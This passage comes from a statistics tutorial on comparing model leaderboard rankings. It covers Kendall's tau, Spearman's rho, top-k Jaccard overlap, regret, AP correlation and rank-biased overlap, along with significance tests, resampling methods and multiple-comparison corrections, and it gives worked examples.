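Kendall's τ is the better summary when readers need to know how often the estimated ranking orders a pair correctly. Heineman and colleagues chose pairwise accuracy over ρ for this reason when they used small models to predict which training data would work best for large ones. They also calculated ρ, which they describe as more sensitive to large differences in rank, and reached similar conclusions.

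Spearman's ρ is more suitable than τ when a few large errors would do more harm than many small ones. It is also less affected by chance swaps between neighbours. In the earlier example of ten models, six of them equally good, an evaluation that gets every real difference right has an expected τ of 0.67. Its expected ρ is 0.79 if the six are next to each other in the ranking.

A large difference in rank can reflect a small difference in quality. In *TraceDance*, the models ranked second to fifth had pass rates within about two percentage points of each other. Swapping the second and fifth models in a list of nine would lower ρ from 1 to 0.85 and τ from 1 to 0.72, although the two performed almost equally well. Neither coefficient takes the size of score differences into account, so evaluators should report the scores too.

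For small samples, Xu and colleagues recommend ρ when the underlying correlation is weak and τ when it is strong. They prefer τ for large samples and for data with outliers. They based this advice on how accurately each coefficient can be used to estimate the Pearson correlation of a normal population. Someone checking a leaderboard usually wants to know about the order itself, so their choice of coefficient should depend more on which kind of ranking error matters to them than on this advice.

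Reporting both coefficients takes almost no extra work, and *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* does so for its predicted scores. If ρ is close to τ or below it, and both are well short of 1, the reversed pairs are far apart in the ranking, and it is worth checking which models moved and why.

### Errors at the top and at the bottom

Rankings X and Y have the same τ and ρ, although X gets the first five places wrong and Y gets them right. Spearman's ρ depends only on how many places each model has moved, and shifting the same error five places down the list doesn't change those numbers. Reversing both lists also leaves ρ unchanged, so an evaluation that mixes up the best models can score as well as one that mixes up the worst.

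A ranking with a higher ρ can therefore lead to a worse choice of model. W has the highest ρ of the four rankings, 0.903, but it puts the third-best model first. Y has a ρ of 0.818 and puts the best model first.

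## Top-k overlap and Jaccard similarity: checking which models lead

An evaluator who cares mainly about the best models can compare only the *head of the ranking*, its first k places. The *top-k overlap*, o, is the number of models that both rankings put there. *Jaccard similarity* divides the overlap by the number of models that at least one of the rankings puts there. Each ranking contributes k models, and adding the two sets counts every shared model twice, so there are 2k − o different models in all:

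J_k = o / (2k − o)

With k = 3, J_k has only four possible values.

| Models shared | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J_3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A J_3 of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on two of the three leaders. J_k is lower than the share of leaders in common because each disagreement adds two models to the denominator, the one left out and the one that replaced it. The share is o/k = 2J_k/(1 + J_k).

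This conversion doesn't work for averages. If one pair of rankings shares all three leaders and another pair shares one, the average J_3 is 0.6. Converting 0.6 gives 2.25 shared models, but the actual average is 2.

The four example rankings all have a τ of 0.733, but their heads are very different.

| Ranking | J_1 | J_2 | J_3 | J_4 | J_5 | J_6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 |
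| X | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Z | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

### How little the head counts in a long list

Suppose an evaluation ranks 50 models correctly except that it swaps the models in places 1 to 5 with those in places 6 to 10, keeping the order within each group. This reverses 25 of the 1,225 pairs and moves ten models five places each, so Σd² = 250. A second evaluation instead reverses the order of the first five models.

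| Error among 50 models | τ | ρ | J_5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places 1–5 exchanged with 6–10 | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0 |
| Places 1–5 reversed | 0.984 | 0.998 | 1 |

In the first case, τ and ρ are both close to 1, but a shortlist of five would contain none of the five best models. In the second case, the shortlist contains exactly the five best models but ranks the best one fifth.

A whole-list coefficient can also be misleadingly low. Vigna (2014) notes that reasonable rankings tend to agree on the important items and differ slightly on most of the others, which adds noise and lowers τ. If an evaluation ranks the first ten of 50 models perfectly and puts the other 40 in random order, about 390 pairs are reversed and τ is about 0.36.

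### What J_k leaves out

J_k ignores order within the first k places. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) object to set overlap for this reason in *Comparing Top k Lists*, since it would treat two top-10 lists in opposite orders as very close. J_k also ignores how far a model falls once it leaves the top k. J_3 is 0.5 whether the third-best model drops to fourth place or to fiftieth.

J_k is, by contrast, very sensitive to changes at the cut-off. Swapping the models in places k and k + 1 lowers it from 1 to (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for k = 3 and 0.82 for k = 10. Such a swap is often due to chance. In *TraceDance*, one model was clearly first and the next four were nearly level. If those four were equally good, repeating the evaluation would put two of them at random in second and third place. J_3 between the two runs would average 0.53, while J_1 and J_5 would both be 1.

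Exact ties at the cut-off need a rule, because the top k is otherwise undefined. Wang and colleagues report such a tie in their tests of models on network data. On Cornell, a network of 183 web pages, GraphSAGE and MLP were the two most accurate models, and PCNet, HGNN and HGCNN tied for third at 61.08%. On the Airport network, the top three were GraphMoRE, MLP and HGNN. J_3 between the two networks is 0.5 if HGNN gets third place on Cornell, and 0.2 if PCNet or HGCNN does.

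The evaluator could report both values, or the average over the three ways of breaking the tie, which is 0.3. The evaluator could also include all three tied models. The Cornell set then has five members, two of which are in the Airport set, and the Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33.

For larger groups of ties, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) derives a shortcut. If a tied group occupies places t to b and the cut-off k falls inside it, each member is in the top k in a fraction (k − t + 1)/(b − t + 1) of the possible orders. Here the fraction is 1/3, so MLP contributes 1 to the average overlap and HGNN contributes 1/3, for a total of 4/3.

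Breaking ties by name is a poor choice because, if both rankings do it, tied models appear in the same order in each, which inflates the agreement. Corsi and Urbano found this inflation in search results when they broke ties by document number.

### Choosing k

The value of k should depend on the decision the rankings will inform. A company that can carefully test three models needs J_3, and someone choosing a single model needs J_1, which is 1 if both rankings have the same winner and 0 otherwise. An evaluator who publishes a leaderboard for many readers doesn't know how many models each of them will consider, so it makes sense to report several values, such as J_1, J_3, J_5 and J_10.

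Reporting J_k for several values of k also protects against a lucky or unlucky cut-off. J_k can go up and down as k grows. For W, it rises to 1 at k = 3, falls to 0.60 and returns to 1 at k = 6, so someone who picked k after seeing these numbers could make W look perfect or mediocre. A gap in the reference scores is a good reason to prefer a particular cut-off, but the evaluator should choose the cut-off before looking at the estimated ranking.

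k is best kept small compared with the number of models, because large sets have to overlap. Two top-8 sets drawn from ten models share at least six models, so J_8 cannot be below 0.6. Ranking Y has this minimum value. Even for small k, some overlap is expected by chance, and the significance tests in the next section allow for it.

### Top-1 agreement and regret

Top-1 agreement, or J_1, treats every wrong winner as equally bad. *Regret* measures how much the mistake costs. It is the true score lost by choosing the model that the estimated ranking puts first:

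regret = (true score of the best model) − (true score of the chosen model)

Suppose models A, B, C and D have true scores of 82, 81, 79 and 71. Ranking Y puts A first, so its regret is 0. Z puts B first and has a regret of 1 point, W puts C first and has a regret of 3, and X puts D first and has a regret of 11. W, X and Z all have a J_1 of 0, although choosing by Z would do almost no harm.

True scores are usually unknown, so researchers use reference scores, which tend to exaggerate regret if their errors are independent of the estimated ranking. This is because the highest reference score is probably a little too high by chance. For example, suppose two models would each answer 70% of all questions correctly, and the reference test has 100 questions. The true regret is zero whichever model is chosen, but if the models' results are independent, the measured regret averages about 2.6 points.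 If the estimated ranking reuses the reference questions, the measured regret can instead be too low, because the same chance errors raise the chosen model's score in both.

Regret can also be used to judge shortlists. If the company's trials are accurate, it will find the best model on its shortlist, so regret depends only on how good that model is. X's shortlist of D, E and A has a J_3 of only 0.2, but its regret is 0 because it contains A. Z's shortlist of B, C and D has a higher J_3 of 0.5, but the company would miss A and lose a point.

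When there is a reference order but no scores, an evaluator can give the better models more weight. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software for several such measures. One of them, rank-biased recall, compares an unordered set with a ranking. With its parameter at 0.5, the best model gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. X's shortlist scores 0.59 and Z's scores 0.44, whereas J_3 is higher for Z's shortlist.

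### Kendall's τ among the leaders

To check the order of the best models, an evaluator can calculate τ_k, which is τ computed on only the top k models in the reference ranking. Ranking Z places the reference ranking's top five models in the order B, C, D, E, A, which reverses four of their ten pairs, so τ_5 is 0.2.

τ_k and J_k each miss changes that the other detects. If the first five of 50 models swap places with the next five but keep their order among themselves, τ_5 is 1 and J_5 is 0. If the order of the first five is reversed instead, τ_5 is −1 and J_5 is 1. An evaluator who reports both would catch either error.

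The models must come from the reference ranking. If they came from ranking Z, the top five would be B, C, D, E and F, which are in perfect order, so τ among them would be 1 and would not reflect the fall of A. It also helps to choose k large enough to give a reasonable number of pairs. Three models form only three pairs, so without ties τ_3 can take only four values: −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1.

### AP correlation

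J_k and τ_k both need a cut-off. A *top-weighted measure* uses the whole list but penalises errors near the top more heavily. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) adapts τ to do this. The result is AP correlation, or τ_AP, named after average precision, a standard score for search results.

For each model in the estimated ranking except the first, count how many of the models above it really belong above it. Let C(i) be that number for the model in place i. Dividing by i − 1, the number of models above it, gives the share in the correct order. τ_AP is the average of these shares, rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

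τ_AP = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summed over i = 2 to n

Ranking X begins D, E, A, B, C. The shares for places 2 to 5 are 1/1, 0/2, 1/3 and 2/4, and the other five are 1. They add up to 6.83, so τ_AP = 2 × 6.83/9 − 1 = 0.52. Ranking Y has its errors lower down, and its τ_AP is 0.83.

If errors are spread evenly over the list, the expected τ_AP equals τ. Yilmaz and colleagues proved that τ_AP is lower than τ when errors are more likely near the top and higher when they are more likely near the bottom. In one of their comparisons of search systems, τ was 0.733 overall but −0.378 among the ten best, and τ_AP was 0.609.

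However, τ_AP can be higher than τ even when a ranking misplaces the best model. Ranking Z puts the best model, A, seventh, but its τ_AP is 0.78 and its τ is 0.73. A's share is 0/6, but the other eight shares in the average are all 1 because each of those models has only better models above it.

τ_AP also depends on which ranking is the reference. If Z were the reference and the alphabetical order the estimate, it would be 0.46. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging the two values when neither ranking is the reference, which gives 0.62 here.

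Like τ, τ_AP counts a chance reversal of two nearly equal models as a full error. *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) proposes rank correlations that account for whether score differences are statistically significant.

### Rank-biased overlap

*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) combines the overlap at every cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for lists that may be incomplete or contain different items, such as the results of two search engines. Let A_d be the overlap of the first d places divided by d. Then

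RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, is the probability that an imaginary reader who starts at first place in both lists continues from each place to the next. This reader looks at 1/(1 − p) places on average, which is 5 for p = 0.8, 10 for p = 0.9 and 20 for p = 0.95. An evaluator who expects readers to consider about k models can set p to 1 − 1/k.

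For ranking Z, A_d is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 at the first six depths and 1 from the seventh on. With p = 0.8, the weights of those six depths are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.102, 0.082 and 0.066. It is quickest to subtract the weighted disagreements from 1:

RBO = 1 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 1/2 + 0.128 × 1/3 + 0.102 × 1/4 + 0.082 × 1/5 + 0.066 × 1/6) = 0.62

This treats agreement beyond tenth place as complete, since both lists contain the same ten models. RBO depends heavily on p. For Z, it is 0.31 with p = 0.5 and 0.79 with p = 0.9, so a value reported without its p is almost meaningless.

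If the leaderboards publish only their first few places, the evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest RBO that the hidden places allow. For example, if only the top three of W and of the true ranking are visible and p = 0.8, RBO must be between 0.45 (if the lists share no other models) and 0.72 (if they agree completely from there on). Webber and colleagues also define a single estimate, which assumes that the agreement at the end of the visible part continues.

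### Distances between top-k lists

Fagin and colleagues had earlier extended the count of discordant pairs to lists cut off at k. They compare all models that appear in either list and treat a model missing from a list as ranked below everything on it. This settles the order of every pair except those where both models are on one list and neither is on the other. Each such pair gets a fixed penalty between 0 and 1, where 0 assumes the rankings agree on the pair's order and 1/2 is neutral.

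The top three of the true ranking are A, B, C and those of X are D, E, A, which makes five models and ten pairs. A ranks above B and C in both lists, so these two pairs add nothing to the distance. The pairs A–D and A–E are reversed. The four pairs that match B or C with D or E also count as reversed, because each list contains only one of the two models and so ranks it above the other. The remaining pairs, B–C and D–E, each appear in only one list, so they receive the penalty. The distance is therefore 6 with a penalty of 0, or 7 with a penalty of 1/2. If the two lists shared no models, it would be 9 or 12.

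Unlike J_3, this distance reflects order within the top three. With a penalty of 0, it is 3 for both W, which has the right three models in reverse order, and Z, which lacks A but has the other two in the right order. Fagin and colleagues argue that a reversed list should be about halfway between an identical list and one with no shared items. With a penalty of 0, the reversed list's distance approaches that halfway point as k grows.

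They also define a distance based on the average overlap across depths 1 to k. For k = 3, the average of A_d is 0.5 for W, 0.11 for X and 0.39 for Z. This average is similar to RBO, but it weights every depth equally and stops at depth k.

### Comparing values from different measures

The measures have different scales and even put the four example rankings in different orders.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
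|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ρ | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| J_3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regret, in points | 3 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| τ among the best five | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| τ_AP | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| RBO, p = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Y does best or ties for best on every measure except ρ. W comes second on RBO but last on τ_AP, because it reverses the order of the first three models, which makes two of the nine shares 0.

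The same number can mean different things on different measures. A τ of 0.5 means that three quarters of all pairs are in the right order, while a J_3 of 0.5 means that two of the three leaders match and does not measure agreement on the other models. Random orders have an average τ of 0, but their average J_k and RBO are above 0 because neither measure can be negative. A complete reversal of ten models has a τ of −1 but an RBO of 0.25 at p = 0.8.

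Wang and colleagues compared the leading models on nine networks using J_3 and a version of Spearman's ρ in which the top three models keep their ranks and all the others are tied. Between networks with similar geometry, J_3 averaged 0.567 and ρ averaged 0.539. Between networks with different geometry, the averages were 0.159 and 0.036. The J_3 average of 0.159 is about what chance would produce, since random top threes from the 12 models they compared would average 0.16.

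To find out which of two evaluations matches the reference better, we therefore have to use the same measure, the same set of models and the same k or p for both.

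## Significance tests and confidence intervals for ranking agreement

Many leaderboards have only ten or twenty models, so two rankings can agree fairly well by luck. A significance test shows how often luck alone would produce agreement at least as strong as what the evaluator found. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a coefficient such as τ, given the limited number of models or test items used to compute it.

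### Testing whether two orders are related

The usual *null hypothesis* is that the two rankings are unrelated, so every order of the models is equally likely in the estimated ranking, whatever the reference ranking is. The *p-value* is the probability of agreement at least as strong as that observed if this hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

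A *permutation test* calculates p by counting orders. Ten models can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Rankings W, X, Y and Z each have six discordant pairs, and 4,015 of these orders have six or fewer, so the probability of agreement at least this strong by chance is 4,015/3,628,800, or 0.0011. A *two-sided* test also counts the orders that disagree at least as strongly (τ ≤ −0.733), which doubles p to about 0.002.

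Longer lists have too many possible orders to check them all, so software shuffles one ranking at random thousands of times. If b of B shuffles agree with the other ranking at least as strongly as the real ranking does, then p = (b + 1)/(B + 1). The added 1 counts the real ranking as one more shuffle, so p can never be 0. Shuffling also works with ties, because each shuffle keeps the tied scores.

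There is also a quick approximation. If the orders are unrelated and have no ties, both coefficients average 0 and have variances of

Var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

Var(ρ) = 1/(n − 1)

For longer lists, τ and ρ are both approximately normally distributed if the two rankings are unrelated. With ten models, the standard deviation of τ is then 0.248, so a τ of 0.733 is 2.95 standard deviations above 0. The normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.003, close to the exact value of 0.002.

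The normal approximation is less accurate for ρ. The standard deviation of ρ under the null hypothesis is 0.333, which gives p = 0.007 for ranking W (ρ = 0.903) and p = 0.025 for ranking Z (ρ = 0.745). Many programs use a t distribution instead and report 0.0003 and 0.013. When two approximations differ this much, a permutation test is better.

Very short lists cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a perfect match has a two-sided p of 2/24, or 0.083. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. A perfect or fully reversed match gives p = 0.017, but a single swap of neighbours raises it to 10/120, or 0.083. In long lists, even very weak agreement is enough for significance.

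| Models | Smallest τ with two-sided p below 0.05 | Reversed pairs at that τ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.87 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 24% |
| 29 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 43% |

### Testing the overlap among the leaders

The same null hypothesis works for the head of the ranking. If the orders are unrelated, the estimated top k is a random set of k models out of n. The number of models it shares with the reference top k then has a *hypergeometric distribution*:

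P(o shared) = choose(k, o) × choose(n − k, k − o) / choose(n, k)

Here choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The average overlap is k²/n.

With 29 models and k = 5, two random rankings have an average of 25/29, or about 0.86, top-five models in common. The probability of sharing three or more is (2,760 + 120 + 1)/118,755, or about 0.024, and the probability of sharing four or more is about 0.001. The average J_5 expected by chance is about 0.10, and a J_5 of 0.43 (three shared models) is already significant at the 5% level. These p-values are one-sided because only a large overlap counts as agreement.

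Top-k overlap gives little evidence when both k and the number of models are small. With ten models and k = 3, there are 120 possible top threes. Rankings W and Y have all three top models right, so p = 1/120, or 0.008. Z has two right (p = 0.18) and X has one (p = 0.71). For k = 1, the probability of picking the winner by chance is 1/n, so with 20 or fewer models, a correct pick never gives a p below 0.05.

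### Why a small p-value does not show a match

A small p-value is evidence only that two rankings are related. Few evaluators seriously doubt this, since most leaderboards include some models that are much stronger than others on almost any test. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, report p below 0.001 for two rankings of 29 models, even though τ_b is only 0.51, which means that about a quarter of the model pairs are reversed.

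Adding easy comparisons lowers p without making the ranking more useful. For the ten similar models in the earlier example, where τ is 0.20, an exact test gives p = 0.48. Adding the ten weaker models lowers p to less than one in a million.

A large p-value doesn't show a mismatch either. Four models in exactly the right order have p = 0.083 because the list is short.

### Testing whether agreement is high enough

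An evaluator who wants to replace a long test with a short one needs to know whether τ is above a required level. If the evaluator will accept at most a tenth of the model pairs in the wrong order, τ must be at least 0.8. The null hypothesis is then that τ is 0.8 or less, and the evaluator can reject it if the whole confidence interval lies above 0.8.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, set out the standard formula, which uses Fisher's transformation. For τ, the 95% interval runs between

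tanh(arctanh(τ) ± 1.96 × √(0.437/(n − 4)))

For ρ, the square root is √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)). With ten models and τ = 0.733, the interval for τ runs from 0.39 to 0.90. So although p is 0.002, the share of reversed pairs could be from 5% to 31%.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how many models a study needs. To put the lower end of the interval above 0.8, a study needs 17 models if the observed τ is 0.9 and 72 if it is 0.85.

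These figures assume that the scores are roughly normal and that the models are independent. Deutsch and colleagues found that the scores in their summarisation data were not normal, and recommended resampling instead.

### Resampling the items

The scores used to produce a ranking form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. *Item resampling* draws columns at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table. The evaluator recalculates the rankings and τ, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the τ values as the confidence interval. The interval shows how much τ might change for the same models on a new set of similar items.

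*Model resampling* draws rows instead. Its interval applies to other models like these, tested on the same items. Drawing both rows and columns gives an interval that applies to new models on new items.

Resampling models instead of pages can change the interval a great deal. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) ranked 16 models that convert page images into text, first on 1,355 digital pages and then on scanned copies of the same pages. The two rankings had a τ of 0.80. Resampling pages gave a share of reversed pairs between 6.7% and 13.3%, which corresponds to a τ between 0.73 and 0.87. Resampling models gave a τ between 0.59 and 0.95, an interval almost three times as wide. The narrow interval is right for a user who cares only about these 16 models, but a user who wants to know whether next year's models will rank in the same order on scanned and digital pages needs the wide one.

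In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) removed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, because the style of the answers revealed which were correct. The ranking of 14 models on the remaining questions had a Spearman's ρ of 0.915 with the ranking on the full test. They report an interval of 0.81 to 0.99 from resampling the questions, and note that they held the models fixed. Fisher's formula, which treats the models as a sample, gives about 0.69 to 0.98.

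Deutsch and colleagues tested which kind of resampling best predicts results on new data, using three datasets in which people had scored the output of summarisation systems. They randomly split the systems and the input documents in half, calculated a 95% interval for an automatic metric's Pearson correlation with the human scores on one half, and checked whether the interval contained the correlation on the other half. They did this 1,000 times per dataset.

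| What they resampled | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

They concluded that resampling both systems and inputs is best because the resulting intervals contain the second half's correlation closest to 95% of the time. But 95% is too high a target, since the second half's correlation is itself uncertain. If both halves are equally precise, an interval that contains the true correlation 95% of the time will contain the second half's correlation only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, resampling only the systems does fairly well, and resampling both gives intervals that are too wide on two of the datasets. Resampling only the inputs gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard.

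Even a well-constructed interval may be too wide to be useful. Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-2's ranking of 16 summarization systems with the human ranking and found a 95% interval for τ from −0.09 to 0.84 when they resampled both systems and input documents. ROUGE-2 could be reversing anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half of the system pairs.

### Getting item resampling right

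The evaluator should score every model on the same resampled items. The same questions tend to be hard for all models, so a draw with many hard questions lowers all their scores together and changes the order less than separate draws would. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resamples whole tasks for this reason, and when models tie in a draw, it splits the positions they occupy equally among them. The evaluator should use the same draw for the reference and estimated rankings if they share items, and separate draws if their items are different.

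Related items should be resampled as a group. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research ideas proposed by four language models, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. The six comparisons in a group involve the same four proposals, so they aren't independent. Resampling whole groups made the confidence intervals for the models' abilities 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons did. The gaps between the models were large enough that their order was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

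Some studies draw a smaller set of items without replacement. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) did this with an 899-question benchmark and compared each new order of the top ten models with the original order. The average τ was 0.97 with 90% of the questions, 0.93 with 70% and 0.89 with 50%. A subset with 90% of the questions is almost the same test, so scores on it differ from the full scores by only about a third as much as scores on 899 new questions would differ from the models' true averages. With half the questions, the two differences are about equal, so 0.89 is a better guide to sampling error than 0.97.

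Resampling can also make a difference between two evaluations look more certain than it is. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines how standardising the way models are run and scored changes their ranking on cybersecurity benchmarks. The paper resampled the questions 5,000 times and calculated ρ between each new ranking and the fixed original ranking. Every 95% interval excluded 1, which the paper treats as evidence that standardisation changed the rankings.

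This test is too easy to pass because ρ cannot exceed 1, so the interval includes 1 only if at least 2.5% of the resamples reproduce the original order exactly. Neighbouring models in the study often had overlapping intervals, and random swaps between them could keep ρ below 1 in every resample even if standardisation had no effect. The rank changes of individual models are stronger evidence. One model rose six places, with an interval of three to seven, and another fell seven, with an interval of five to nine.

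### Problems with resampling models

Drawing models with replacement creates ties that were not in the data. On average, ten draws from ten models include about 6.5 different models, and a tenth of the pairs are two copies of the same model, which tie in both rankings. These ties lower a tau-a of 0.733 to an average of 0.66 in the resamples, so tau-b is the better choice here.

The problem is more serious for top-k measures, because the best model is missing from 35% of the draws, and in others its copies fill several of the first k places. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing smaller sets of models without replacement or by leaving out one model at a time.

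In large samples, the ties stop mattering for τ and ρ. Lin and Han (2023), in *On the failure of the bootstrap for Chatterjee's rank correlation*, note that resampling gives valid results for both coefficients as the sample grows. They prove that it fails for Chatterjee's newer coefficient when the two variables are unrelated, and their simulations suggest that it also fails when they are related. With a strong correlation and 10,000 observations, one type of 95% interval contained the true value only 77% of the time. So an evaluator can't assume that resampling works for every ranking measure, or that a result about large samples holds for ten models.

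Models from the same family create another difficulty because they share training data and methods, so they tend to have similar strengths and rank near each other. Suppose 12 models come from three families of four. Both rankings keep each family together and put the families in the same order, but the orders within families are unrelated. All 48 pairs of models from different families are concordant, as are about half of the 18 pairs within families, so τ is about 0.73. The usual test treats the 12 models as independent and gives p = 0.001. But the rankings agree only on the order of the three families, and two random orders of three families match one time in six.

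Resampling whole families allows for this, but three families are too few to resample. The evaluator can also leave out each family in turn, as Thellmann and colleagues did with 17 families in their main statistical analysis, and should report if the result depends on one family.

### Comparing two estimated rankings

One inexpensive test can match the reference ranking significantly better than another even if the confidence intervals for their coefficients overlap. Both coefficients depend on the same reference ranking and the same models, so they tend to be too high or too low together, and the difference between them can be estimated much more precisely than either one. Deutsch and colleagues found that nearly all the intervals for the summarisation metrics they compared overlapped, but some of the differences between metrics were significant.

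Williams' test from 1959 allows for this dependence. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two estimates with the reference, and r₁₂ the correlation between the estimates. Mrkvička and Radimský (2026), in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors*, give a simpler version that goes back to Harold Hotelling:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2(1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂))]

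The evaluator compares t with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Williams' version has an extra term in the denominator. Suppose there are ten models, r₁ is 0.9 and r₂ is 0.8. If r₁₂ is 0.8, t is 1.01 and p is about 0.35. If r₁₂ is 0.95, t is 2.10 and p is about 0.07. The difference of 0.1 is stronger evidence in the second case because the two estimates share most of their errors.

The formula is for Pearson correlations of normally distributed data. Ranks are not normally distributed, so the formula is only approximate for ρ, and Mrkvička and Radimský point out that it does not apply to τ.

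Williams' test can also miss real differences. Deutsch and colleagues compared the metric ROUGE-1 with a damaged copy that scored only a random part of each summary's words. The damaged copy should be worse, but the test almost never detected this when they compared whole systems. The test detects more differences when correlations are high. For one language pair in a 2019 machine translation competition, where the metrics' correlations with human scores averaged 0.9, it found 81 significant differences among 231 comparisons. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three differences remained significant.

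A *paired swap test* makes fewer assumptions. If the two estimates are equally good, it shouldn't matter which of them a score came from. The evaluator puts both sets of scores on the same scale, then swaps the two scores for each model and item with a probability of one half. The evaluator recalculates both coefficients and their difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the ROUGE-1 experiment, this test detected the damaged copy more often than Williams' test or paired resampling did. Paired resampling redraws the same models and items for both estimates and looks at the spread of the difference.

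If there are no item scores, the evaluator can instead swap each model's ranks between the two rankings, as Mrkvička and Radimský propose. Ten models have only 1,024 patterns of swaps, so a computer can try them all. With five models there are 32 patterns, and the two-sided p can't be below 2/32, or about 0.063. Swaps can create ties, although Mrkvička and Radimský present the method as free of the ties that resampling creates. If A is first and B second in one ranking, and the other ranking reverses them, swapping only A's ranks leaves the two tied in both. Tau-b is therefore safer here as well.

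Swap tests also assume that the two estimates are interchangeable, not just that their coefficients are equal. This may be false if, for example, the estimates have the same τ but their errors are of different kinds. A significant result could then come from some other difference between them.

### The claim that significance tests do not apply

*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* states that significance tests "do not apply to these measures", which include τ and ρ. When it compares two automatic judges, it treats differences of up to 0.005 in either coefficient as not significant.

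One possible reason for the remark is that familiar tests such as the t-test need many separate values to compare, while each pair of leaderboards has only one τ. Resampling and swapping solve this by recalculating τ many times. Each of the study's three datasets had 25 to 54 search queries and 35 to 59 systems, so the study could have resampled the queries, the systems or both.

The remark is right that testing whether the leaderboards are related at all would have been pointless, since every τ in the comparison was above 0.7. But the study's question is whether one judge can replace another, and a paired test can help answer that.

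The 0.005 cut-off also corresponds to a different number of reversed pairs in each dataset. With 35 systems there are 595 pairs, and each additional reversed pair lowers τ by 0.0034, so a difference of two pairs counts as real but a difference of one does not. With 59 systems, the difference must be at least five pairs. In the dataset with 35 systems, two of the judges had τ values of 0.911 and 0.929, a difference of about five pairs. Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.86 to 0.94 for the lower value alone. The difference between the judges will be less uncertain than this interval suggests, because both ranked the same systems and were compared with the same human ranking, but only a paired test can show how much less.

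### Finding out which pairs are resolved

A single coefficient can't show which parts of a ranking to trust, so it is often more useful to test each pair of models. For every item, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's. If the m differences have an average of d and a standard deviation of s, then

t = d / (s/√m)

and the pair is *resolved* if the difference is significant. Neuhof and Benjamini use such tests to work out a range of possible ranks for each model.

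After testing the pairs in both rankings, the evaluator can separate the discordant pairs into two groups. If both rankings resolve a pair, they really conflict on it. If either ranking doesn't resolve it, the reversal may be due to chance. Ranking X has six discordant pairs, which are much stronger evidence of disagreement if all six are in the first group than if all six are in the second.

Rankings can agree closely even when some pairs of models are too close to tell apart. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, the top-ten order had an average τ of 0.89 even with half the questions, but models less than about two percentage points apart were not significantly different. This limit is expected with 899 questions. If two models get different results on 10% of the questions, a two-point difference needs about 960 questions to reach p = 0.05.

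### Multiple comparisons

Ten models have 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, an evaluator who tested every pair at the 5% level would still find about two significant differences on average. There are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, p must be below 0.0011.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m for m tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure.
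- **Benjamini–Hochberg** finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose that five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20. Four are significant at the 5% level without a correction. One remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, and Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg only limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits a search for patterns, while Holm is better when a single wrong claim about two models would do harm.

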